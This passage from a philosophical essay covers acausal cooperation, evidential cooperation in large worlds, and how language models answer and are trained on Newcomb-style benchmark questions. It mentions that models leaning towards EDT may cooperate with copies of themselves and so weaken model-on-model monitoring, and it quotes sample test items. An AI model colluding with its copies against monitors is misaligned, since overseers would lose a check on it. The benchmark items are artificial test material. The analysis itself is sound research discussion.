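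Drescher can do more, because on his view the being one helps need not be the being who helps in return. Someone who would hurt weaker beings for a small gain should expect that stronger beings who reason the same way would hurt them. Drescher therefore recommends extending moral consideration widely, but not to beings that make no choices, meaning that they don't compare alternatives and select one for the sake of a goal. In his view, the symmetry between oneself and others doesn't extend to such beings.

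However, this reason weakens as people become more secure. A comment on the forum essay *Acausal normalcy* suggests that more powerful beings have less interest in such cooperation, and that a being who knew it had no equals or superiors would probably have no interest in it. Humans are in roughly that position relative to fish, unless stronger beings who reason as we do exist elsewhere in a large universe.

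It is also unclear why a selfish person should choose such a generous rule. "Spare every being that makes choices" would protect Nora if stronger beings followed it too, but "spare every being that can understand this argument" would protect her equally well and leave her free to catch fish. Drescher can answer that stronger beings might draw their own line just above human beings. That possibility is a reason for some caution, but nobody knows how likely it is, and Nora would certainly have to give up catching fish if she spared all choosers.

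The line between beings that compare alternatives and beings that don't is in the wrong place if it is supposed to show whom we may hurt. A newborn probably doesn't compare alternatives but does feel pain, while a chess program compares millions of them to win and presumably feels nothing. A defender could include newborns by pointing out that every adult was once an infant whom somebody made sacrifices to feed. Caring for an infant would then be like taking only one box in Newcomb's problem when the million is already visible. This argument is ingenious, but it applies only to what adults once were, so it doesn't cover fish. A reason for sparing fish that depends on stronger beings existing would also disappear if we discovered that there were none, although a hook would hurt the fish as much as before.

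Kant's test doesn't depend on such discoveries, but it doesn't clearly protect animals either, because they can't act on principles. Korsgaard argued in 2018 that people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and that it would be arbitrary not to do the same for other sentient creatures. Chignell (2020) sees a major problem in the premise that extends her argument from people to animals.

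Someone who simply cares about the fish doesn't need any of these arguments. If throwing it back makes them worse off by 1 and spares the fish a harm of 2, they should throw it back as long as they give its welfare more than half the weight of their own. CDT and EDT agree about this, since nobody else's choice is involved.

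## Cooperation with agents whom no act can reach

The argument for cooperating with a copy applies at any distance. Nora's copy could be in the next room or in a galaxy so distant that no signal will ever pass between them. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argued on this basis that people should give weight to the values of distant beings who will never learn that humans exist. Other writers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

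### How the argument works

If the universe is as large as many cosmologists think, it probably contains a great many intelligent beings whom nobody on Earth could ever reach, and some of them probably think about choices much as people do. Oesterheld expects these beings to want different things, because a decision theory specifies only how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are. Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, for example, both reject CDT but have very different values.

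Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. They could remove a little more suffering, which is worth 1 unit to them, or build a society of happy artists and scientists, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world full of art and misery, and could easily relieve the misery. Neither can affect the other, but if they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will too, and each does better by their own standards if both help.

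A person's own choice is more valuable as evidence about distant agents than about nearby ones. In another of Oesterheld's examples, 20 similar players each choose between $5 for themselves and $2 for every other player. They get $5 each if all of them take the money and $38 each if all of them give. One player is about to post a generous reply when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, says that 18 of the other 19 will take the $5. The player's own choice now provides hardly any further evidence about what the others will do, so EDT recommends taking the $5 too. People on Earth often have such information about one another, but nobody has any about the choices of beings in unreachable galaxies. Oesterheld therefore thinks that correlated choices matter little among people on Earth but a great deal across the universe.

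ECL and acausal trade both rely on acausal considerations, which are reasons to act based on a correlation with another agent's choice and not on any causal effect. In acausal trade, each agent predicts the other in detail, perhaps by studying its program, and helps only if it predicts that the other will help in return. Each agent must therefore predict a prediction of itself, which can lead to an endless loop. ECL, by contrast, requires only that the agents be similar. Oesterheld thinks people could practise ECL now, whereas writers mostly discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent AI.

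### Counting the gains and losses

Suppose Ines wants less suffering everywhere. A million distant agents share her values, and another million care only about art. Each of them can serve their own values or help the other camp. Helping adds 3 units of value by the other camp's standards and subtracts 1 by the helper's own. If Ines helps, each of the 2 million is a millionth more likely to help too.

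| If Ines helps | Expected change in what she values |
|---|---|
| She gives up a unit of her own | −1 |
| 1,000,000 like-minded agents are each a millionth more likely to give up a unit | −1 |
| 1,000,000 art lovers are each a millionth more likely to add 3 units | +3 |
| Total | +1 |

EDT therefore recommends helping. Under CDT only the first row counts, so Ines should keep her unit.

The verdict changes if the correlation is weaker. Let N be the number of agents in each camp and p the amount by which her choice raises each one's probability of helping. The total is then 3Np − Np − 1 = 2Np − 1, so helping is better when

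p > 1/(2N).

With a million agents in each camp, she should help only if p is above one in 2 million. If p is one in 4 million, the expected gain is 0.75 and the expected cost is 1.25, so she shouldn't help. With a billion agents in each camp, one in 4 million is far more than enough.

A larger number of agents doesn't make helping better if her choice is much less correlated with the choices of agents who have different values. Suppose her choice raises the probability of the same choice by p for each like-minded agent and by q for each art lover. Helping is then better when 3Nq > 1 + Np. When N is large, her own unit hardly matters, but q must still be more than a third of p. Otherwise she should keep her unit, however large N is.

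Nguyen and Aldred (2024) give a similar example in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. A person can take $1 for their own values or spread $3 equally over the values of a million agents. The person is one of 10,000 agents in that million who share the same values. Either choice raises the probability that another agent will choose the same way, by 0.002 if that agent shares the person's values and by 0.001 otherwise. Taking the dollar is then worth about $21 to the person's values, and spreading the $3 is worth about $30. If the 0.002 were 0.003, taking the dollar would be slightly better, though both would be worth about $31.

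Nguyen and Aldred call the size of this ratio "highly contested". The ratio could well be high, since agents who share someone's values may also resemble them in other ways. Oesterheld points out that EDT is compatible with almost any values. This shows that q can be above zero, but not that it is more than a third of p.

Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers may also seem too much like Pascal's mugging. Oesterheld replies that if a choice makes each of a billion agents 1 per cent more likely to help, one can expect 10 million more of them to do so. This is close to certain if the agents' choices are mostly independent, just as a box of a million balls almost certainly contains some blue ones if each ball has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. In a companion piece, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), Nguyen and Aldred accept that the objection would apply if there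 were a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing nobody. They think this is unlikely unless one is very confident of CDT. But the correlation might also depend on one uncertain fact, such as whether intelligent beings elsewhere reason anything like humans. If they probably don't, helping will most likely result in a loss.

Some agents might even tend to do the opposite of what Ines does. This can only be so common, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Oesterheld scores helping as 1 and not helping as 0, and calculates that the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents is at least −1/(4(n − 1)) and can be as high as 1/4. For a million agents the lower limit is about −0.00000025, so an average agent has far more to gain from positive correlations than to lose from negative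 ones, though Ines could be an exception.

### Unknown values and the need to reject CDT

Ines has never met the art lovers and might misjudge what they want. Suppose her attempts to help succeed only a fraction e of the time, and theirs do too. In the original example, the expected gain falls from 3 to 3e while the loss is still 2, so cooperating is worthwhile only if e is above two-thirds. With far more agents and equally strong correlations, e only has to be above one-third.

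Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. An agent that served all of them except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one experience repeated forever. Oesterheld thinks a slightly inaccurate attempt to serve another species' values would still be worth much more than nothing. He adds that Ines doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. If the values of intelligent beings are close together, an attempt that misses one species' values will probably suit another's, but if they form small, widely separated clusters, it may suit nobody.

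She might decide to look after her own values because they are the only ones she is sure anybody holds. Oesterheld answers that she doesn't know how common her values are in the universe either. People on Earth disagree about what matters, so she has little reason to think her values are more typical than her neighbours'. This is a good reply to the claim that her values deserve more weight, but it doesn't show that she can serve the others well. Nguyen and Aldred think the main practical implication is to build advanced AI systems that cooperate with other value systems, since such systems could learn much more about what distant agents want.

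Distant agents also don't all choose between the same two options, "help" and "don't help". Nguyen and Aldred suggest that these agents still face the same abstract decision, whether to commit to benefiting everyone who takes part. They mention an argument in unpublished work that the differences in options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant, but they disagree with it.

The most basic objection to ECL is that it requires rejecting CDT, which many philosophers accept. Someone who hedges between CDT and EDT might still follow ECL because of the evidentialist's wager. Oesterheld also offers followers of CDT a weaker version, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation the universe constantly splits into branches, so many near-copies of Ines will exist in the future. If she commits to cooperating now, she causes all of them to be cooperative, and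 even a follower of CDT can approve of that. But the commitment doesn't affect beings who don't descend from her, and her near-copies will mostly share her values already, so they have little to gain by compromising with one another.

### A change of means

ECL seems to belong to the theory of rational choice because agents can follow it without changing their goals. Ines helps the art lovers only because she expects the universe to contain less suffering if she does. Oesterheld compares agents like her to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. The egoist acts as if she had Catholic goals, but nobody would say she had discovered a new morality.

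He also imagines the same 20-player game played by sadists, with prizes of hours in which they may torture someone. If their choices are strongly correlated, each gets more hours by cooperating. The moral choice would be to defect, since this would mean less torture. The same argument for cooperating applies to sadists and altruists, so it is neutral about ends, as people expect a theory of rationality to be.

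Like Drescher's argument, ECL leaves out some beings who matter morally. Participants can exclude agents who would never take part, because every participant knows that they themselves won't be affected. Oesterheld's example is Alice, who follows CDT and would defect even against her own copy. He and most other people care about Alice's welfare anyway, but not because of ECL.

Beings who can't take part may still benefit indirectly. If many distant agents hate the suffering of fish, Ines has a reason to spare fish for those agents' sake. But as Nguyen and Aldred point out, if many of the agents wanted lots of green triangles because they found them funny, she would have a reason to make green triangles. In both cases her reason depends on what the other participants want.

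### An impartial compromise

The case for counting ECL as ethics starts from how little weight people's own values end up with. Oesterheld considers n agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce b units for its own values or c units for each of k agents chosen at random. If all of them help, each agent's values can expect to benefit n × k/n = k times, so helping is better when

kc > b.

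Oesterheld argues that all participants in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, giving no priority to their own values. A utilitarian and an art lover would then follow the same policy, and some supporters of ECL conclude that a person's own values should hardly affect what they do. If they are right, ECL would settle many ethical disputes in practice, although the two sides would still disagree about what is valuable.

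Oesterheld uses Harsanyi's theorem to get a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. The theorem's requirement to respect unanimous preferences is easier to accept here than in judging what is best for society, because the participants are looking only for gains by their own standards. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and different weights favour different participants.

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who own cakes and can send them to one another. The first exchange in the table is his, and the second would also leave everyone better off.

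| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a strawberry cake | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Value of a vanilla cake | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No exchange | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla: 3 | 3 vanilla: 3 | 1 strawberry: 1 |
| First exchange | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla: 5 | 1 strawberry: 4 | 2 vanilla: 2 |
| Second exchange | 2½ vanilla: 5 | 2 strawberry: 8 | 1½ vanilla: 1.5 |

Player 2 prefers the second exchange and player 3 prefers the first. Oesterheld looks for weights that give all participants the same gains, which requires a common scale for their utilities. Treutlein suggests in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that participants might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. The first exchange gives gains of 2, 1 and 1, with a product of 2. The second gives gains of 2, 5 and 0.5, with a product of 5, so it is better by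 this standard. Doubling one player's numbers would double both products, so the comparison doesn't require a common scale. But Treutlein notes that some participants can occasionally do better by leaving the compromise together.

Treutlein suggests treating the choice of a compromise as a coordination problem, in which participants try to predict what others will choose. On this approach, player 3 should accept the smaller gain if that is what everyone expects. Whether it is fair for player 2 to gain ten times as much is an ethical question, and ECL by itself gives no reason to ask it.

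People with purely personal ends also gain nothing from ECL. As Nguyen and Aldred observe, nobody in a distant galaxy can give Ines ice cream. She can benefit only if she cares about what happens there. The same is true of people whose ethics consists entirely of rules for their own conduct, though Oesterheld thinks most people who refuse to murder would also like fewer murders to happen elsewhere.

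In a note in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai separates morality as what one should value from morality as cooperation and compromise. His list covers only what to value, so it leaves out "some kind of grand acausal bargain". ECL falls under cooperation, since Ines values the same thing before and after she learns about it. Even if every civilisation followed the same compromise, this would not be evidence of a fact about what everyone should value.

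Ethics also includes what people owe one another, and a fair compromise could be part of that. But it is hard to see how Ines would wrong the art lovers by keeping her unit, because she has promised them nothing and nothing they do for her depends causally on what she does. If self-interested reasoning is her only reason to help, refusing is at most a mistake about how to reduce suffering.

### Two agents that leave the stars alone

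The forum post *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025) responds to Wei Dai's distinction with two imaginary AI systems, both of which decide against settling many star systems. Angel-4 does so because of acausal trade with aliens who may have developed earlier, or because it suspects that a more powerful AI is simulating it and will reward good behaviour. DeepSaint-2 does so because it cares about alien civilisations that might otherwise never emerge or might lack resources. The post points out that it would be hard to tell the two apart by their behaviour alone.

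We can tell them apart by changing what they believe.

| New belief | Angel-4 | DeepSaint-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No other agent will ever reward restraint, causally or acausally | Settles the stars | Leaves them alone |
| CDT is correct, and nobody is running a simulation | Settles the stars | Leaves them alone |
| Its trading partners would prefer the stars to be full of green triangles | Makes green triangles | Leaves them alone |

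The second row has to exclude a simulation because Angel-4's good behaviour would cause a simulator to reward it, so Angel-4 would have a reason to behave well even under causal decision theory.

The first row also depends on how Angel-4 makes decisions. If it follows policies it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation, as some relatives of FDT recommend, it may still leave the stars alone after finding out that nobody will reward it. It would then be like the hitchhiker who pays after reaching town. To tell it apart from DeepSaint-2, we would have to suppose that it never thought a reward was possible.

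DeepSaint-2's concern for aliens doesn't guarantee that it will leave every star alone either. Suppose it accepts EDT and cares equally about civilisations everywhere. If settling one star system would be evidence that distant agents will protect three others, it should settle that system. It would leave the stars alone in all such cases only if it thought settling them was wrong regardless of what happened elsewhere. Someone deciding how far to trust DeepSaint-2 or Angel-4 would need to know its reasons, because Angel-4 could abandon its restraint after changing its mind about physics or decision theory.

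The post infers from examples like this that many ethical systems reflect truths about groups of interacting agents, and that one of Wei Dai's first three alternatives is therefore probably correct. This doesn't follow, because truths about which arrangements work well among agents with different goals are truths about compromise, which Wei Dai had set aside. Such truths could exist even if there were no facts about what to value.

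The post also expresses doubt that decision theory had much influence on modern ethics, because the United Nations made genocide a crime in 1948, before anyone had described the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The dates show that the drafters didn't rely on the formal theory of the dilemma, but the benefits of cooperation could still have had an influence, since people can learn from experience that restraint is beneficial without having a theory of it.

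### Norms for many civilisations

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, thinks people focus too much on acausal trades between two parties. He proposes that they instead ask which norms a great many civilisations would find agreeable, an approach he calls "acausal normalcy". He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something similar for a long time, although few would describe their work this way.

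Critch's first point is that civilisations don't have to simulate one another to reach an agreement, because they can reason with proofs. Let x be the claim that two civilisations both keep some norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose that both adopt the policy of keeping the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would guarantee x. In symbols, the policy makes it true that □(□x → x) → x. The result that Critch recommends, Payor's Lemma, then shows that they will keep the norm:

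1. x → (□x → x), by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because whatever follows from a provable claim is also provable.
3. □x → x, from step 2 and the policy.
4. □(□x → x), because steps 1 to 3 are a proof of the part in brackets.
5. x, from step 4 and the policy.

The reasoning looks circular but ends after a few steps, which avoids an endless loop of predictions. However, the proof works for any norm. Two civilisations could use it to agree to leave each other alone or to make green triangles, so they need another way to choose a norm.

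Critch suggests that the most widely acceptable norms concern respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems more important than "follow this season's fashions", and he thinks many civilisations would agree. The same kind of norm would require aliens to get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. Beings who have something to protect and might meet a stronger neighbour would plausibly accept such norms, but a civilisation with no equals is less likely to.

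He does not expect such norms to be compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. He also leaves open whether civilisations would respect boundaries for their own sake or because doing so is useful, and suggests that evolution and discussion can turn one kind of value into the other. Angel-4 might likewise come to care about the aliens themselves after leaving the stars alone for a long time in the hope of a reward. Its decision theory would then help to explain why it cares about them, but would no longer be its only reason for leaving the stars alone.

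Critch's later paper, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), is more explicit about the gap between agreement and value. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's coordination games, such as one in which two people have to meet in Paris without having arranged a time or place. Most people would try the Eiffel Tower at noon, because they expect others to. Critch then imagines asking members of many different civilisations whether something is good or bad, with everyone trying to give the most common answer. If that answer would be "good", he calls the thing "Schelling-good", which he stresses is not the same as being good.

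The answer can also depend on how one phrases the question. Critch's method can be applied, for example, to "Is stealing bad?" A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* imagines a civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders. Its members might accept that "yes" is the most common answer but still think the question combines two different acts. If Critch asked separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, they might expect everyone to call the first bad and the second good. Civilisations that want to agree on a norm therefore first have to agree on which acts to group together, and a civilisation that steals from outsiders has an obvious interest in how those acts are grouped.

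## Language models tested on Newcomb-like questions

Anyone can ask a language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that learns to produce text from human writing, which decision theory it follows. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have a test for this called DTBench, most of which Oesterheld wrote. It consists of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies. To write the answer key, its makers had to decide which questions in decision theory have correct answers.

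### The answer key

Answers to 407 of the questions are scored as right or wrong. These questions measure capability, such as whether a model can work out what CDT would recommend in a given situation. The other 130 are unscored and record attitudes, such as what the model itself would choose when CDT and EDT disagree.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reproduces samples of both capability and attitude questions. In a capability question, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and wonders whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. Someone who would take both boxes if she saw a full one, but only one if she couldn't see, might do better with the mask on. Given enough detail about Alice and the predictor, people who disagree about how many boxes to take can still agree about whether the mask would help her. In an attitude question,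 two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma one after the other, and the second doesn't see the first's choice. The possible answers are "cooperate" and "defect". Followers of CDT and EDT can understand this question equally well and answer it differently.

A second specialist, Emery Cooper, checked every scored answer independently. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the scored questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing.

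Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the scores, says the attitude questions are left unmarked because they have no objectively correct answers. Cooper and colleagues say only that final answers to conceptual questions are hard to verify in general. A realist who believes there is a fact about how many boxes to take can accept Cooper and colleagues' reason and reject Epoch AI's. Leaving the questions unmarked is sensible either way, just as an exam on religion can test what Catholics and Calvinists believe without marking the candidates' own faith.

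The attitude questions could have an answer key too if everyone agreed on a measure of success. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises many decision theorists for holding strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without ever specifying such a measure. It proposes expected utility under an explicit causal model of the problem. But a key based on that measure would favour whichever side already accepted it.

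The distinction between capability and attitude questions is also unclear in places. One sample that Kundu and colleagues label as an attitude question describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and late waking, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. The answer seems to be no under any decision theory. In another attitude question, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also answer "no" because they don't think the assistant has a duty to mention everything.

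Capability questions can also be controversial. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Critics say that EDT advises against smoking in this case. Many of its defenders reply that a person who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about their genes by giving in to it. By design, DTBench contains very few problems of this type, and its answer key doesn't assume that the critics are right.

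### What the models answer

Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with higher capability scores also gave more answers that favour EDT over CDT. In 2026 the test's makers calculated the correlation between capability and agreement with EDT for newer models. It was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and about 0.8 for all models together, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. Capability scores can therefore predict about 94 per cent of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models, 30 per cent among OpenAI's and 64 per cent overall (the squares of the correlations).

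The finding is better described as a tendency of more capable models to reject CDT than as a tendency to accept EDT, because FDT gives the same answers as EDT to nearly all the attitude questions. When researchers asked openly which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, put Newcomb's problem to seven models from different companies, and all seven took one box. By contrast, taking both boxes was the most common answer in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, at about 39 per cent. Six of the models also answered the Smoking Lesion, and all six chose to smoke. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but so does EDT as many of its defenders understand it.

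The same test then changed the possible million dollars to $1,001 and left the other box at $1,000. DeepSeek's model assumed a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and calculated

one box: 0.99 × 1,001 = $990.99

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = $1,010.01.

DeepSeek's model switched to taking both boxes, and so did Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test's author suggests that models which switched had not been reasoning from principle. But EDT recommends both boxes here unless the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time, so DeepSeek's model was applying a principle correctly. Grok, made by xAI, calculated roughly the same figures and still took one box, which is harder to justify. Claude stayed with one box by comparing $1,001 with $1,000, as if the predictor never made a mistake. It added that the size of the million had been part of the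 appeal of taking one box, much as MacAskill found when he lowered the stakes for himself.

The wording of a question also matters. In another informal test, even the most capable models answered very differently when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position. Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when given this instruction. Models may therefore be deferring to experts in some answers that favour CDT, or they may take the instruction as a hint about the answer the questioner wants. In either case, a model that always names FDT as the correct theory can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

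### What the models do

Anthropic records its models' attitudes because those attitudes might affect behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that models disposed towards EDT may cooperate better with copies of themselves, even without communicating. This could make it harder to use such models to monitor one another, but easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models behaved in a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a figure, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. When they didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, cooperated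 most often at 80 per cent, and less and less often as similarity rose further.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly referred to their own points and seldom to the players' combined welfare. Their cooperation therefore looks more like that of a selfish follower of EDT than like kindness. But they didn't follow EDT consistently. When the researchers described the same figures as percentages of difference, Google's Gemma cooperated only if the other player was 0 per cent different. Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini responded to similarity scores based on random coin tosses and die rolls. Such scores are no evidence of how another player will choose, so EDT gives no reason to respond to them.

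### Training Kimi to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested whether changing a model's behaviour would also change its attitudes. Kimi K2.6 was trained on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, played against another copy of itself, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In one version, two stalls at a fair must each decide whether to keep the standard price or slash it. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory".

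Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded every answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose that 14 answers cooperate and two defect, with the payoffs from Nora's game. Their grades are

cooperate: (13 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.73

defect: (14 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.87.

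The group's average is about 0.88, so the training makes defecting more likely and cooperating less likely. With these payoffs, a defecting answer scores the same 17/15 points (about 1.13) more than a cooperating one in every mixed group. If all 16 answers cooperate, each gets 1, and if all 16 defect, each gets 0. In both cases every answer matches its group's average, so the training reinforces nothing, and the rule never takes into account that the answers score higher when all of them cooperate. It compares answers while holding the other 15 fixed, which is how CDT compares acts.

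The average grade fell as training went on. Some readers took this as proof that the method was badly broken. Others replied that the theory predicts this, since Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a broad class of learning methods can settle only on the kind of behaviour that CDT recommends. If the researchers had rewarded each answer for the group's total points, the training would have favoured cooperation.

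Defecting against a copy does not by itself show that a model follows CDT. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same probability of cooperating may still act differently. If that probability were known exactly, Kimi's choice would provide no further evidence about the copy's, and EDT would recommend defecting. Suppose instead that every probability from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The copy would then have a two-thirds chance of cooperating if Kimi cooperated and a one-third chance if Kimi defected. Their choices would match two-thirds of the time, below the 75 per cent EDT requires for cooperation in this game.

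More surprisingly, Kimi's stated opinions changed as well. In 1,000 answers about which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench, 24 of its attitude answers moved from EDT to CDT and only two moved the other way. Of those 24, only three were answers to questions about prisoner's dilemmas between copies. Seven were to questions involving predictors, and three were to abstract questions about the theories themselves.

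In one attitude question, Kimi was asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT in light of a 2013 survey in which LessWrong users favoured one-boxing by about nine to one. It chose CDT 12 per cent of the time before the training and 25 per cent afterwards. Other answers were harder to reconcile with each other. After the training, Kimi answered 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a copy is irrational. Most LessWrong users recommend cooperating, yet Kimi answered no all 20 times when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same situation.

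### Three explanations

In one online discussion of the correlation, a participant called it proof that a model's values can drift while its developers are only trying to make it more capable. Another replied that CDT is objectively wrong, so the models are just becoming less confused about decision theory. A third explanation is that the models repeat the views favoured in their training text. These explanations lead to different predictions about future models.

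| Explanation | If the training text were different | If ability stayed the same but the rewards changed |
|---|---|---|
| Able reasoners converge on a truth | Better models would still reject CDT | They would still reject CDT, unless the rewards damaged their judgement |
| Models repeat their training text | Models would favour whatever the new text favoured | Attitudes would change little |
| Training shifts values as a side effect | The text would matter less than the rewards | Attitudes would follow the rewards |

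A correlation between capability and attitudes is consistent with at least three explanations. Newer models reason better than older ones, but they have also been trained on more writing about decision theory and had more training of other kinds. Among Anthropic's leading models, attitudes correlate with release date as closely as with capability, at 0.97. Anything else that changed steadily over the same years would fit the data equally well.

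Oesterheld and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree and the more capable ones are just better at working out what EDT recommends. Among models that did equally well on the capability questions about a particular scenario, the generally more capable ones still chose the EDT answer to that scenario more often. This suggests that skill at applying EDT is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from insight, from text or from training.

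The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is a problem for the view that models are converging on a truth, because the truth about Newcomb's problem shouldn't depend on who built the model. A defender can reply that some training makes progress towards the truth less steady. Those who instead explain the models' attitudes by their training text suggest that Anthropic uses more writing from LessWrong, and that other companies train their models on Claude's output. If so, the attitudes of different companies' models are not independent. But without knowing what text the companies used, one could explain almost any pattern of attitudes this way. Academic philosophers have also written a great deal in favour of CDT.

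Kimi's conflicting answers about LessWrong fit the explanation from text fairly well, since mentioning the forum may make the model more likely to use the forum's arguments. One commenter on the experiment suspects that models tell users what the users expect to hear. People who ask about FDT, a niche theory, probably favor it. That would help explain why the wording of a question affects models' answers so much, though people's answers to philosophical questions also vary with the wording.

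The Kimi experiment is the best evidence for the third explanation, because the researchers changed the rewards and Kimi's attitudes changed as a result. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90 per cent of the capability questions correctly, and any loss of ability was hard to distinguish from chance. But the experiment shows only that rewards can have this effect. The researchers chose an unusually simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. The effect is also in the wrong direction to explain the correlation, since rewards of this kind push models towards CDT, while better models have been moving away from it. One of the test's developers infers that companies haven't yet done much training of this kind. Rewards for teamwork would push models away from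 CDT, but nobody has shown that they caused the trend.

### Whether models' agreement would be evidence

If every company's best model came to reject CDT, however the question was phrased, their accuracy on the scored questions would not show that they were right. People trust a calculator with long sums because it gets short ones right, but Fable 5's score of 98 per cent does not justify the same trust about Newcomb's problem, since an informed defender of CDT could get that score too. The score shows that a model can tell what each theory recommends, and the dispute is about which recommendation to follow.

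General skill at judging arguments would be more relevant. Cooper and colleagues test this separately by having models rate 1,461 arguments on topics that include decision theory. They score the models by how closely their ratings match those of human experts, most of which are Cooper's. If the models that do best also reject CDT, they may have good judgement or may simply share the experts' outlook. A test whose human raters favoured CDT might give different models the highest scores.

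A realist might treat agreement among models as weak evidence of a fact about rational choice, provided that the models had reached their views independently. An anti-realist would take it to show that minds of a certain kind end up with similar attitudes after similar training. Continuing disagreement would not rule out such facts, because training can lead some models into error.

For a realist, the Kimi experiment raises a doubt similar to Sharon Street's evolutionary objection. The rewards made Kimi more inclined to call CDT correct, and would have done so whether or not it is. The same doubt would apply to a model that rejected CDT because its developers had rewarded teamwork. Anyone who dismisses Kimi's new opinion for this reason should also ask what produced the opinions they share.

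Where a model's opinion came from matters less when the model gives an argument that people can check. After an early trial run of the training, Kimi argued that the nine-to-one majority on LessWrong was weak evidence for EDT. Many of the one-boxers prefer FDT, and the forum's founder had argued publicly for one-boxing, so its users had probably influenced one another. The rewards may have made Kimi more likely to look for this argument, but it is a good one, and it applies equally to a majority among language models that have learned from the same text.
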